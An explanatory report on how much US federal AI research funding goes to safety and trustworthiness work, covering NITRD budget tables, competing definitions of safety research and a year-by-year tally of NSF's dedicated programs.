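# How much US federal AI research funding goes to safety and trustworthiness

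## What the share measures and which research counts

About twenty US federal agencies fund research on artificial intelligence (AI), and the government publishes yearly tables of their spending. The tables have no line for research that makes AI systems safe, robust, understandable or otherwise trustworthy, and no official figure for it exists. Its share of the total can only be estimated, and the estimate depends heavily on which research is counted.

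Estimates of the share at the National Science Foundation (NSF) vary widely with how grants are counted. *Trust Issues*, an analysis of grants from 2018 to 2022 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, estimated that NSF programs devoted to trustworthiness received around $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million for AI, or 2.5 percent. It also sorted a sample of grants from NSF's computing directorate by topic and arrived at 10 to 15 percent.

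### The safety share as a fraction

The safety share is money for safety or trustworthiness research divided by all federal AI research money. Both parts need a definition.

The denominator, total federal AI research funding, is easier to determine than the numerator. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) compiles federal computing research budgets. Agencies sort their spending into 12 subject categories, called Program Component Areas, one of which is AI. They also report an AI crosscut, the AI-related part of their spending in the other eleven. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the President's request for fiscal 2026 at $1.8 billion for the AI category alone and $2.8 billion with the crosscut. If $100 million of that went to safety research, the safety share would be about 5.5 percent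 of the smaller total and 3.5 percent of the larger. An estimator who uses the larger total also has to search the crosscut for safety work, or the share will come out too low, since a grant on privacy-preserving machine learning may well be listed under Cyber Security and Privacy.

No table reports the numerator, federal funding for AI safety and trustworthiness research. NITRD describes six focus areas within the AI category, including the security and resilience of AI systems, but gives dollar amounts only by agency. Anyone estimating the numerator has to work from program names, grant abstracts or research papers and decide case by case what counts.

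Five agencies matter most for the evidence. NSF supports basic research outside medicine and is one of the main federal funders of university research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs research programs for the military and reports its computing budget separately from the rest of the Department of Defense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, works on technical standards and the science of measuring AI models. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) links this work to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The Department of Energy funds AI research and large scientific computers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund medical research and report more AI-related money under other categories, mainly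 data analysis, than under AI itself.

### From a request to a grant

A published figure can describe money at any of several stages. The President sends Congress a request, normally by the first Monday in February, for the fiscal year that begins on October 1. Congress can approve, change or reject it, and the resulting funding law is the enacted appropriation. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains that Congress votes on budget authority, the legal power to make commitments that will lead to payments, rather than directly on spending. An agency uses that power when it signs a grant or contract. The binding commitment is an obligation, and the payment that follows is an outlay.

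The budget stage matters greatly for fiscal 2026, because Congress gave NSF 124 percent more than the President requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The NITRD tables for that year list final budget authority for 2024 and enacted appropriations for 2025, but they still use the President's request for 2026, even though they came out after Congress had acted. A safety share calculated from the 2026 figures therefore reflects a plan that Congress did not adopt.

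Budget authority does not automatically become grants either. NSF has two years to commit a year's appropriation, though a policy adviser quoted in Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* says it has traditionally done so within the first. The Congressional Research Service warns that reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could affect how agencies use their 2026 money.

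Multiyear awards add another distortion. An NSF standard grant provides a fixed amount for a fixed period, and NSF normally obligates all of it at the start. NSF funds a continuing grant in installments. A three-year safety project worth $900,000 can therefore appear as $900,000 in one year and nothing in the next two, or as $300,000 in each year.

Agencies can also change how much of an award they commit up front. The tracking project Grant Witness (2026) found that NSF cut its new graduate fellowships from 2,300 to 1,500 in 2025 but still obligated more money for new awards, because it committed all three years of each fellowship up front. NIH is also committing more money this way. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counted 601 competitive NIH research awards with several years of funding up front by May 15 of fiscal 2026, worth $402 million, compared with 162 worth $79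 million at the same point a year earlier. If one agency makes this change and another does not, the safety share can rise or fall with no change in the research.

### The NIST list

The usual starting point for the numerator is a list in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. It names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

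- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, without failure, under given conditions. NIST treats accuracy and robustness under this heading.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades safely when it cannot.
- Accountable and transparent: people can obtain information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them.
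- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST wrote its list for organizations that build or use AI, and the list is only loosely suited to sorting grants. The characteristics overlap and can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Other lists are longer, and the one in *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) includes usability, availability and the ethical collection of data. The paper traces the idea of trustworthy AI to trustworthy computing, which NSF has funded under a series of program names since 2001.

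The NIST list may also change. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes that the AI Action Plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A revision is in progress, and it may change or remove some of the wording on fairness.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

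The narrow definition covers only safety research, which is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or unintended behavior. In practice, it centers on advanced, general-purpose systems. Typical projects would be developing a training method that keeps a language model from pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or testing whether a model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

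The middle definition adds three kinds of technical work on any type of AI system. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. Interpretability is the study of why a system produces its outputs. Assurance means methods for producing evidence that a system will behave as required, such as formal proofs or structured testing.

The broad definition is trustworthiness research. It adds fairness, privacy, transparency, security and reliability, and so comes close to the NIST list.

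In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus in practice on what counts as AI safety. They argue that the field should include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, so that work on bias and privacy counts alongside work on catastrophic risks. Many safety researchers, they observe, would accept this definition in principle but in practice reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They want funders and policymakers to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

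That is a reasonable argument about how to set priorities. But if a budget is measured with a single total for everything from biased hiring software to AI-assisted terrorism, readers can't see which problem gets the money.

Other papers classify this research differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classifies robustness and interpretability as safety, and fairness, privacy and transparency as ethics. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary and treats defenses against deliberate attack as a separate subject.

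### Three test grants

Three invented grants of $1 million each show what the definitions do to a count.

A grant to make a vision model more accurate in fog fails the narrow test because it concerns the ordinary performance of a perception system and names no harm to prevent, though a generous reader might count it if the abstract mentioned self-driving cars hitting pedestrians. Under the middle definition, the grant counts as robustness research if the team studies why a model trained in clear weather fails when conditions change, and how to prevent that. Gathering a million foggy pictures and training a larger model to top a benchmark would instead be capability research, whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more or do it better. NIST's list doesn't separate the two kinds of work, because it puts accuracy and robustness under one heading. Read literally, that heading would bring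 nearly every machine-learning grant into the broad definition, so a usable count has to exclude work that only improves accuracy.

Another team builds a model that learns from the records of several hospitals without exposing any patient's data. This work counts only under the broad definition, and only if the team contributes something to privacy itself, such as a new algorithm. If the team instead uses existing privacy software to predict which patients will develop an infection, the grant is application research, which uses existing AI methods to answer a question in another field. This is different from "applied research" in federal budgets, which means original investigation directed at a practical aim. Work on robust vision for cars, for example, can be applied research in the budget sense without being application research.

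The last team trains a model to spot intruders on a computer network. None of the three definitions covers this work, because it uses AI to protect the network, whereas securing AI means protecting the AI system itself.

The answer would reverse if the project were changed slightly, to protect the detector from attack. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) explain in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that such detectors learn a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. An attacker can feed the detector gradually stranger data until malicious activity looks normal. Making the detector resist this attack is robustness research, so the grant would count under both the middle and the broad definition.

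| Invented grant | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model in fog | No | Yes, if the aim is robustness | Yes, if the aim is robustness or reliability |
| Privacy-preserving hospital model | No | No | Yes, if it advances privacy methods |
| AI that detects network intrusions | No | No | No |
| Variant: protecting the detector from attack | No | Yes | Yes |

If the three original grants made up the whole federal AI budget, and the fog project were about robustness, the safety share would be zero under the narrow definition, one third under the middle one and two thirds under the broad one.

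Official categories don't clearly separate using AI for security from securing AI. NITRD's focus area on security and resilience combines the interpretability and controllability of AI systems with "countering AI-driven cyber threats". Research that stops a model from helping hackers fits the narrow definition because it prevents misuse, while research that hardens ordinary networks against hackers who use AI is cybersecurity. Even if the government published a dollar figure for this focus area, the figure would include both kinds of research.

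### Research that serves safety and capability at once

Some projects are hard to classify because the same result makes a system both safer and more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out that a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if someone uses it maliciously. They tested how far common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability.

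They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen general benchmarks in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and put every column on the same scale. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most and captured about 71 percent of the variation. A model's capability score is its position along that direction, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

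Two common tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlate with general capabilities at 78.7 percent and 62.1 percent. General capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treat only values below 40 percent as low. A project to raise a model's MT-Bench score could therefore be labeled "alignment" but consist largely of capability research. However, the finding is about benchmarks, and such a project could still be useful for safety despite the high correlation.

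*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends judging such cases by whether the work improves safety relative to capability, and measuring its effect on general performance. For the fog grant, this would mean also testing accuracy on ordinary images. The work would look like robustness research if the method helped in fog and changed little elsewhere, and like capability research if it raised every score.

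The rule depends on results, but a grant abstract is written before there are any. Estimators have to go by the stated aim, and applicants to a program with "safety" in its name have an incentive to state a safety aim. The Federation of American Scientists gave each grant a primary research direction and, where it seemed to have several aims, a second or third. The numerator then depends on which directions are counted. A $1 million grant for a method that is mainly meant to be more accurate but is also easier to interpret adds nothing if only the primary aim counts, $1 million if any safety aim is enough, and $500,000 if the estimator splits it evenly.

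## What the government's AI budget tables show

Federal agencies had $3.9 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body, published these figures in its May 2026 NITRD supplement. The totals are the denominator for calculating safety's share of the funding, and the supplement's categories give some idea of where safety money could be.

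| Millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI crosscut | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| All AI research | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
| Defense department and DARPA | 805.6 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Nondefense AI research | 3,105.7 | 3,336.8 | 2,186.7 |

Congress did not adopt the President's request for 2026, which would have reduced the crosscut by 46 percent and the AI category by 22 percent. AI research outside the AI category would therefore have lost a larger share of its funding than research inside it.

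### Why AI money appears in two places

An agency reports a program in the AI category if it is mainly about AI. If the program is mainly about something else, such as robotics, the agency reports all the money under that other category and lists the amount that supports AI in the crosscut. A $10 million robotics program with $3 million of machine-learning research would appear as $10 million under robotics and $3 million in the crosscut. Adding the crosscut to the total for all computing research would count the same money twice.

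The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) places general methods for machine vision and chips designed for neural networks in the AI category, for example. Robots go under robotics, and broad questions about how people and machines interact have their own category.

In practice, agencies have some freedom in where they report AI spending. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, originally planned to spend $62.7 million on AI in fiscal 2025, all of it listed in the AI category. The May 2026 supplement shows $158.2 million for that year, all of it in the crosscut. Anyone who searched only the AI category for safety projects would now miss ARPA-H.

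NIH accounts for more than half of the crosscut. In all three years, about 40.3 percent of its money for large-scale data management and about 37.7 percent of its money for human interaction with computers count as AI-related. The proportions in its other categories also barely change, even though the 2026 request would have cut NIH's computing research by two fifths. NIH seems to apply fixed ratios instead of adding up its AI projects each year. If so, there may be no list of projects behind its AI figures that an estimator could search for safety work.

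The totals also change between editions. In November 2024, the Council put AI research for fiscal 2024 at $3.0 billion, including supplemental funds. In May 2026, it put the same year at $3.9 billion, with the Department of Energy, NSF and NIH each reporting an increase of over $200 million. The earlier figure reflected enacted appropriations and the later one final budget authority, but the Council does not explain the revision agency by agency. It says only that actual investments in priority areas tend to exceed requests. A $100 million safety program would be 3.3 percent of the earlier total but 2.6 percent of the later one.

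### The nondefense figure

Policy papers often quote a smaller total that leaves out the military. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. SCSP (2024), a white paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, gives a figure of roughly $3 billion a year for AI research.

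The May 2026 tables give similar numbers once military funding is subtracted. For fiscal 2024, they list $359.4 million in the AI category and $123.9 million in the crosscut for the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. They list $322.3 million for DARPA in the AI category and have no DARPA row in the crosscut. Subtracting these three amounts leaves $3.1 billion. The same subtraction for fiscal 2025 leaves $3.3 billion.

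The match with the familiar $3.3 billion figure is partly a coincidence. NITRD describes its online figures as "nondefense investments", but its $3,316.1 million total for the fiscal 2025 request includes $313.8 million for DARPA and $362.3 million for the rest of the defense department. Without them, the request is about $2,640 million. If CSIS took its figure from this page, it quoted a total that includes defense, while the nearly identical number in the later tables covers only nondefense research.

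The "nondefense" label was probably accurate when NITRD began using it. An older version of NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists a fiscal 2021 request of $912 million for nondefense programs directly related to AI and $590.5 million for AI work in other categories, a total of about $1.5 billion. NITRD later added defense rows but kept the label. The interagency group that coordinates this research, which NITRD now calls the Super Intelligence R&D working group, still describes the dashboard as nondefense.

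The mistake matters for the safety share because DARPA has funded well-known work on the robustness of AI systems. An estimate that counts this work in the numerator has to keep DARPA's AI funding in the denominator. Someone who trusts the label could easily think the total excludes DARPA when it includes it.

The "nondefense" total still includes some nuclear weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has its own row, with $60.0 million for AI in 2024 and $85.5 million in 2025. Its projects include using AI to make nuclear warhead development cheaper and faster, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Appendix C* (2024), a list of programs that accompanied the fiscal 2025 supplement. Removing this row as well would lower the 2025 nondefense total to about $3.25 billion.

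### Intelligence agencies and classified research

The May 2026 supplement lists the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, as a NITRD participant. The tables have no row for IARPA or for the office that oversees it. The National Security Agency is also a participant, but the note listing the organizations in the defense row does not include it.

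The gap affects safety estimates in particular. IARPA and NIST have run a program called TrojAI to detect hidden malicious behavior that attackers plant in AI models. The program counts as robustness research under the middle definition. Someone estimating safety's share of funding can add TrojAI's funding to the numerator from other records but has no matching IARPA total to add to the denominator.

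NITRD's budget figures also exclude classified research, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). The federal total for 2025 is therefore higher than $4.2 billion by an unknown amount, and nobody outside the government can tell whether safety makes up a larger or smaller share of the classified research than of the rest.

### Safety in the official wording

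The AI category's focus area on security and resilience is close to technical safety research. It covers the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, and weaknesses caused by exposed data or manipulated models.

Even if the supplement gave a dollar amount for this focus area, the figure would leave out a good deal of safety and trustworthiness research listed elsewhere. The focus area on next-generation research includes making AI "more efficient and robust", which combines robustness with capability research. Research to reduce the risks of AI appears under human-AI collaboration, and methods for testing models appear under standards and benchmarks.

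More of the relevant research falls outside the AI category. "Assured autonomy", meaning autonomous systems that engineers can show to be reliable, comes under networked physical systems. The robotics category covers the physical safety of robots, and data management includes differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting the privacy of people in a dataset. A count based on the middle or broad definition would need figures from at least five categories.

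The fiscal 2025 supplement described the AI category as advancing "responsible research in AI", and its list of topics included the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI and "ensuring safety and security". The new description sets the goal of helping "achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". It still mentions security but drops the words "responsible", "ethical" and "safety". The older description of the cybersecurity category included research on "security, resilience, trustworthiness, and privacy", and the new one leaves out trustworthiness.

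The new wording does not in itself imply a funding cut. It includes interpretability and controllability, which the older description did not mention, so in that respect it is closer to what many safety researchers work on. The tables in the new supplement also cover fiscal 2024, when agencies were working under the old description. The change does show that fairness and social effects, which count only under the broad definition, are no longer official priorities.

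The government could in principle publish separate figures for safety. Advanced wireless research is a subtopic of the communications category but has its own table, which lists $363.3 million for 2024 and $741.8 million for 2025. Congress also required separate reporting for the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centers led by NSF, and the fiscal 2025 supplement gives their budgets by agency. A safety line would take more judgment because safety is a purpose that cuts across technical fields, but agencies already make similar judgments when they estimate the crosscut.

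### Strategic plans and their progress report

The 2023 update of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan lists ensuring the safety and security of AI systems as the fourth of its nine strategies. The third concerns ethical, legal and societal implications, and the sixth concerns measurement and evaluation. The government has not divided its budget by strategy. If it had, the amounts for these three strategies would add up to a rough figure for trustworthiness research.

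NITRD says its accounting "aligns" AI investments with the strategies in the 2019 version of the plan, but the columns of the resulting table are NITRD's 12 subject categories, none of which corresponds to a strategy.

The summary table in the Council's progress report lists the strategies, but it shows each agency's involvement with a cross instead of a dollar amount. Eleven of 21 agencies and offices have a cross for safety and security, compared with 18 for fundamental and responsible research. A cross means "some level of effort", so a single small project gets the same mark as a $50 million program. The report's only funding chart divides the total into the AI category and the crosscut.

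The Council's appendix is more detailed. It lists 17 programs under the safety and security strategy, again without dollar amounts, and they are a strange mixture:

- A NIST project develops standards and test environments for managing the security of machine learning, which clearly belongs.
- A NASA project protects aviation systems from false GPS signals and other attacks. As described, this is ordinary cybersecurity.
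- An NIH committee advises on emerging biotechnologies.
- A DARPA program develops fast learning methods for "same-day autonomy", which sounds at least as much like capability research.
- An Air Force project on navigation has the same description as an Army project on an autonomous Apache helicopter, apparently a copying error.

Several programs more relevant to AI safety are listed under other strategies. NIST's research on explainable and interpretable AI is under ethical and societal implications. Its guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are under shared datasets. The US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is under public-private partnerships. The total budget of the 17 programs would therefore include work that has little to do with AI safety and omit some of the most relevant work in government.

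The list is also likely to become outdated soon. In April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan, and NITRD's *90 FR 17835* (2025) collects the comments it received.

### The nearest thing to safety dollars

The closest thing to a dollar figure for safety in these documents is in the Council's fiscal 2025 supplement, in a table explaining large changes in agency budgets. It lists a request by the National Nuclear Security Administration for an additional $30 million to start building computing infrastructure for red-teaming advanced AI systems, including commercial ones. Much of that would probably count under the narrow definition.

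Other entries combine safety with unrelated work. The Department of Energy requested $28.8 million more for a package that included trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for scientific computing and graduate fellowships. The Department of Homeland Security requested $16 million more for AI security and assurance, together with general software assurance and data protection. DARPA's AI budget was due to fall by $32.8 million as five programs ended. Two of them funded robustness or assurance research, on assured autonomy and on defending AI against deception, but another funded research on giving machines common sense.

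These are requested changes for a single year, so they cannot be added up into a total. They also cover only agencies and categories with changes of more than $10 million, so a large safety program with a steady budget would not appear. The May 2026 supplement has no comparable table and explains the proposed cuts in one general paragraph.

SCSP says AI funding in general is hard to track because of a lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting. It says late and irregular appropriations make tracking even harder, especially for individual programs. SCSP counts over 200 federal AI research programs, which the NITRD tables condense into about twenty rows.

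### The AI part of cybersecurity as a substitute

The AI crosscut has no line for safety. It does have a similar-sounding column, Cyber Security and Privacy, with $151.1 million in 2024, $199.9 million in 2025 and $65.6 million requested for 2026. Security and privacy are both on NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics, and the new description of the cybersecurity category places "particular emphasis" on resilient and secure AI.

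The cybersecurity column may exclude much of the research that belongs in an estimate of safety funding. The notes to the fiscal 2025 tables place "cybersecurity challenges unique to AI", such as exploiting flaws in an AI system's goals, in the AI category. If agencies still follow this rule, they mostly report research on securing AI in that category, and the cybersecurity column largely covers the use of AI to protect other systems.

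The programs in the Council's appendix broadly fit this reading. Under cybersecurity, the Department of Homeland Security lists AI tools that automatically analyze and respond to attacks. The National Security Agency is developing a system that defends networks "at machine speed". But the column also includes some safety research, such as a Homeland Security project to protect the department's own models from adversarial attacks.

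One health agency, ARPA-H, also distorts the trend. The column rose by $48.8 million, or nearly a third, from 2024 to 2025, and ARPA-H accounts for $45.9 million of that. Its contribution rose from $20.0 million to $65.9 million, then fell to zero in the 2026 request. Without ARPA-H, the column would have been almost flat, at $131.1 million in 2024 and $134.0 million in 2025. A reader who took the column for safety spending would mistake ARPA-H's increase for growth in that spending.

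DARPA had $261.9 million for cybersecurity in 2025 but has no row in the crosscut, so the crosscut counts none of that money as AI-related. Yet the appendix lists a DARPA cybersecurity program that trains AI agents to defend networks. DARPA may report that program in the AI category, or the crosscut may be too low, but the tables don't show which.

### NIST's AI line as a substitute

NIST's row in the AI category is the other obvious candidate, because NIST wrote the government's guide to AI risk and housed the US AI Safety Institute. The row shows $41.6 million in 2024, $47.1 million in 2025 and $47.8 million requested for 2026, or 1.9, 2.0 and 2.6 percent of the whole category. The Federation of American Scientists estimated a similar share, 2.5 percent, for dedicated programs at NSF, but that estimate covers entirely separate funding and so doesn't corroborate the NIST percentages.

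NIST's AI work covers much more than safety. One program develops brain-inspired hardware, algorithms and training methods to make AI faster and more energy-efficient, which is capability research. Another applies AI across NIST's scientific fields, which is partly application research. The budget line does not separate these programs from the work on trustworthy AI or show how much went to CAISI.

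NIST's budget line also leaves out safety research at every other agency, including NSF and DARPA. Total federal safety spending could be lower than NIST's figure under a narrow definition of safety, because part of NIST's money goes to other work, or much higher under a broad one.

The line is also a poor guide to trends. The President requested $84.8 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2025, about twice the previous year's amount, to pay for a new AI initiative. The later supplement shows $47.1 million for that year, so NIST did not receive most of the planned increase. For 2026 the line barely changes, but its share of the AI category rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percent because the request cuts other agencies' AI budgets.

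## Dedicated programs at the National Science Foundation

The federal budget has no separate line for AI safety research, so the most direct way to estimate its funding is to add up the programs agencies created for it. Three NSF programs clearly qualify: grants for fairness in AI, run with Amazon; grants for safe machine learning, run with private donors; and an institute for trustworthy AI, funded with NIST. At their peak in fiscal 2025 and 2026, they provide about $9 million a year in public money, or roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of NSF's AI budget.

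### How the tally works

An analyst first lists the dedicated programs, meaning those whose stated main purpose is safety or trustworthiness. The analyst then subtracts money from companies and foundations, because the denominator contains only federal funds, spreads each award evenly over the years it runs, and adds up the amounts for each year.

If an award is worth A dollars, outside funders pay a fraction p of it and it lasts L years, it adds this much to each of those years:

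A × (1 − p) / L

For example, a $9.5 million round of three-year grants, half of it paid for by a company, adds about $1.6 million a year.

Spreading the money over the years each award covers matters because NSF announces awards in bursts. In 2023 it announced both the trustworthy AI institute and its first safe-learning grants, together worth $30.9 million. Counting awards by announcement date would show a huge jump that year and much less afterwards, even though the research continues for years. However, the spread-out totals don't exactly match a budget table, which counts the whole of a standard grant in the year NSF commits it.

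### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and Good Ventures, a foundation, to invite proposals for research on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", or systems with machine-learning components. The invitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required applicants to define safety precisely for the whole system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and support that claim with proofs or rigorous tests. The failures it lists include crashes, unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data, and "competently achieving unintended objectives". Interpretability research was eligible if it could reveal behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

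NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by improving its accuracy on standard tasks, so training a larger vision model to perform better in fog would not have qualified. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against attackers, which many definitions of robustness include.

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller grants could be worth up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

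In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. It made these awards before mid-December 2023 (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Most of the projects concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team is building a monitor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary, and a University of Virginia team generates rare but realistic traffic situations to find faults in driving software. Other teams work on power grids or on safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only two projects focus on generative AI. One, at Harvard, is developing mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended.

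The second deadline was in January 2024. NSF evidently made awards then too, because CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a project that has the program's label but is not among the first 11. The tally below uses the planned $10 million for this round instead of an actual total, so this is the least certain figure in the table.

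Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects in the program. The grant is about a quarter of the $20.9 million for the two rounds. NSF's announcement does not separate public from private money, but the donors' money was to go through NSF's awards, so the $10.9 million probably includes some of it. The tally treats the $5 million as the whole private contribution and divides it equally between the rounds. The donors could observe the review of proposals, but NSF chose the winners.

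The program is now archived and no longer takes proposals. Its grants continue, and any four-year awards from the second round could run into 2028.

### Fairness in AI

NSF and Amazon invited their first proposals in 2019 and made awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The topics included detecting bias in data, explaining automated decisions and proving that certain definitions of fairness are incompatible. Most of this research counts only under the broad definition, but the work on explaining decisions can also count as interpretability under the middle one.

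Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) quotes Henry Kautz, then an NSF division director, as saying NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million over the program's three years. For the last round, NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 grants of up to three years, but it chose 13 teams and said they would receive up to $9.5 million in total. If the program's total stayed near $20 million, about $10.5 million went to the first two rounds.

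Amazon's planned share was therefore about half, though it took no part in choosing the projects. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the program's online award listings already exclude Amazon's money, so halving their total would subtract its contribution twice. The $20 million and $9.5 million figures come from public statements about the program as a whole, so Amazon's share does need to be subtracted from them.

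This program is archived as well. Its last three-year grants would have ended by about 2025 unless NSF extended them.

### The TRAILS institute

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is still running. The University of Maryland announced the $20 million award on May 4, 2023 (*UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The university leads the institute, and the other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. TRAILS was one of seven new AI institutes for which NSF announced a total of $140 million.

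The institute brings machine-learning researchers together with social scientists and legal scholars. They study what makes people trust AI, whether existing technical methods deserve that trust and which policies could help. It also has a public education role.

The tally counts the award as $4 million a year, assuming it lasts five years. According to NSF, the first AI institutes, founded in 2020, received follow-on awards after about five years.

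TRAILS has no reported private funding, but some of its money comes from NIST. A government-wide total can include all of the federal money, as long as NIST's contribution is not counted again under NIST. A calculation of the share of NSF's own budget should exclude that contribution. NSF's announcement does not say how much each agency provides, so $4 million a year is an upper limit on what NSF pays.

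In August 2026, the institute awarded just over $515,000 in seed grants to five projects (Ventsias, 2026). This was its fourth round of seed grants. The institute's $20 million probably pays for these grants, so they should not be counted separately.

### The tally by fiscal year

The table assumes that every grant in the two grant programs ran for three years, beginning in the fiscal year after the proposal deadline. It counts TRAILS from fiscal 2024 because less than five months of fiscal 2023 remained when the university announced it.

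| Fiscal year | Fairness in AI, without Amazon | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, without donors | TRAILS, including NIST | Total, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 0 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 2027 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
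| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Different assumptions would change the 2025 total but not the overall conclusion. The total would be about $8.0 million if all the safe-learning grants lasted four years, or about $7.6 million if NSF awarded only half of the planned $10 million in the second safe-learning round.

The decline after 2026 reflects awards that NSF has already made. New programs could reverse it, but nothing in these three will.

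### Comparison with the 2.5 percent figure

The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's focused programs at around $20 million a year, more than twice the highest total in the table. It named the same three efforts as examples but did not itemize the total. One possible breakdown is the $10 million a year planned for safe learning, $4 million for TRAILS and $6.7 million for an average round of fairness grants.

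If the Federation did something like this, its figure does not correspond to any actual year, because Fairness in AI made its last awards in 2022, before the other two programs began. Nearly $6 million of the sum would be private money. The figure also does not represent 2018 to 2022, the years from which the Federation drew its sample of grants. Only Fairness in AI was making awards then, and the tally does not exceed $3.3 million in any of those years.

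Estimates of NSF's total AI funding also differ. The Federation used a figure of nearly $800 million a year. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2026 budget request, lists $635.65 million for 2024. The Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief* (2026) says NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure. The $8.4 million for 2024 is 1.3 percent of NSF's own figure and 1.1 percent of the Federation's.

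The 2.5 percent figure therefore probably overstates public money for dedicated programs, but it has the right order of magnitude. On either calculation, these programs receive a very small share of NSF's AI funding.

### Safety research in general programs

A tally of dedicated programs misses any safety research that NSF funds through other programs, and the dedicated programs' rules direct some of it there. The safe-learning program did not accept proposals on defending AI systems against attackers. The fairness program told applicants that proposals centered on differential privacy would fit better in Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, NSF's program for cybersecurity and privacy research. The broad definition includes both privacy and defenses against attack, but the table contains little of either.

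Other AI institutes also do relevant research. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) describes 25 of them. The one at the University of Oklahoma has "trustworthy AI" in its name and works on the accuracy and reliability of AI for weather forecasting. The University of Washington leads an institute on AI for the safe control of complex systems, and the University of Texas at Austin leads one on the theory of machine learning, partly to make applications such as self-driving cars safer.

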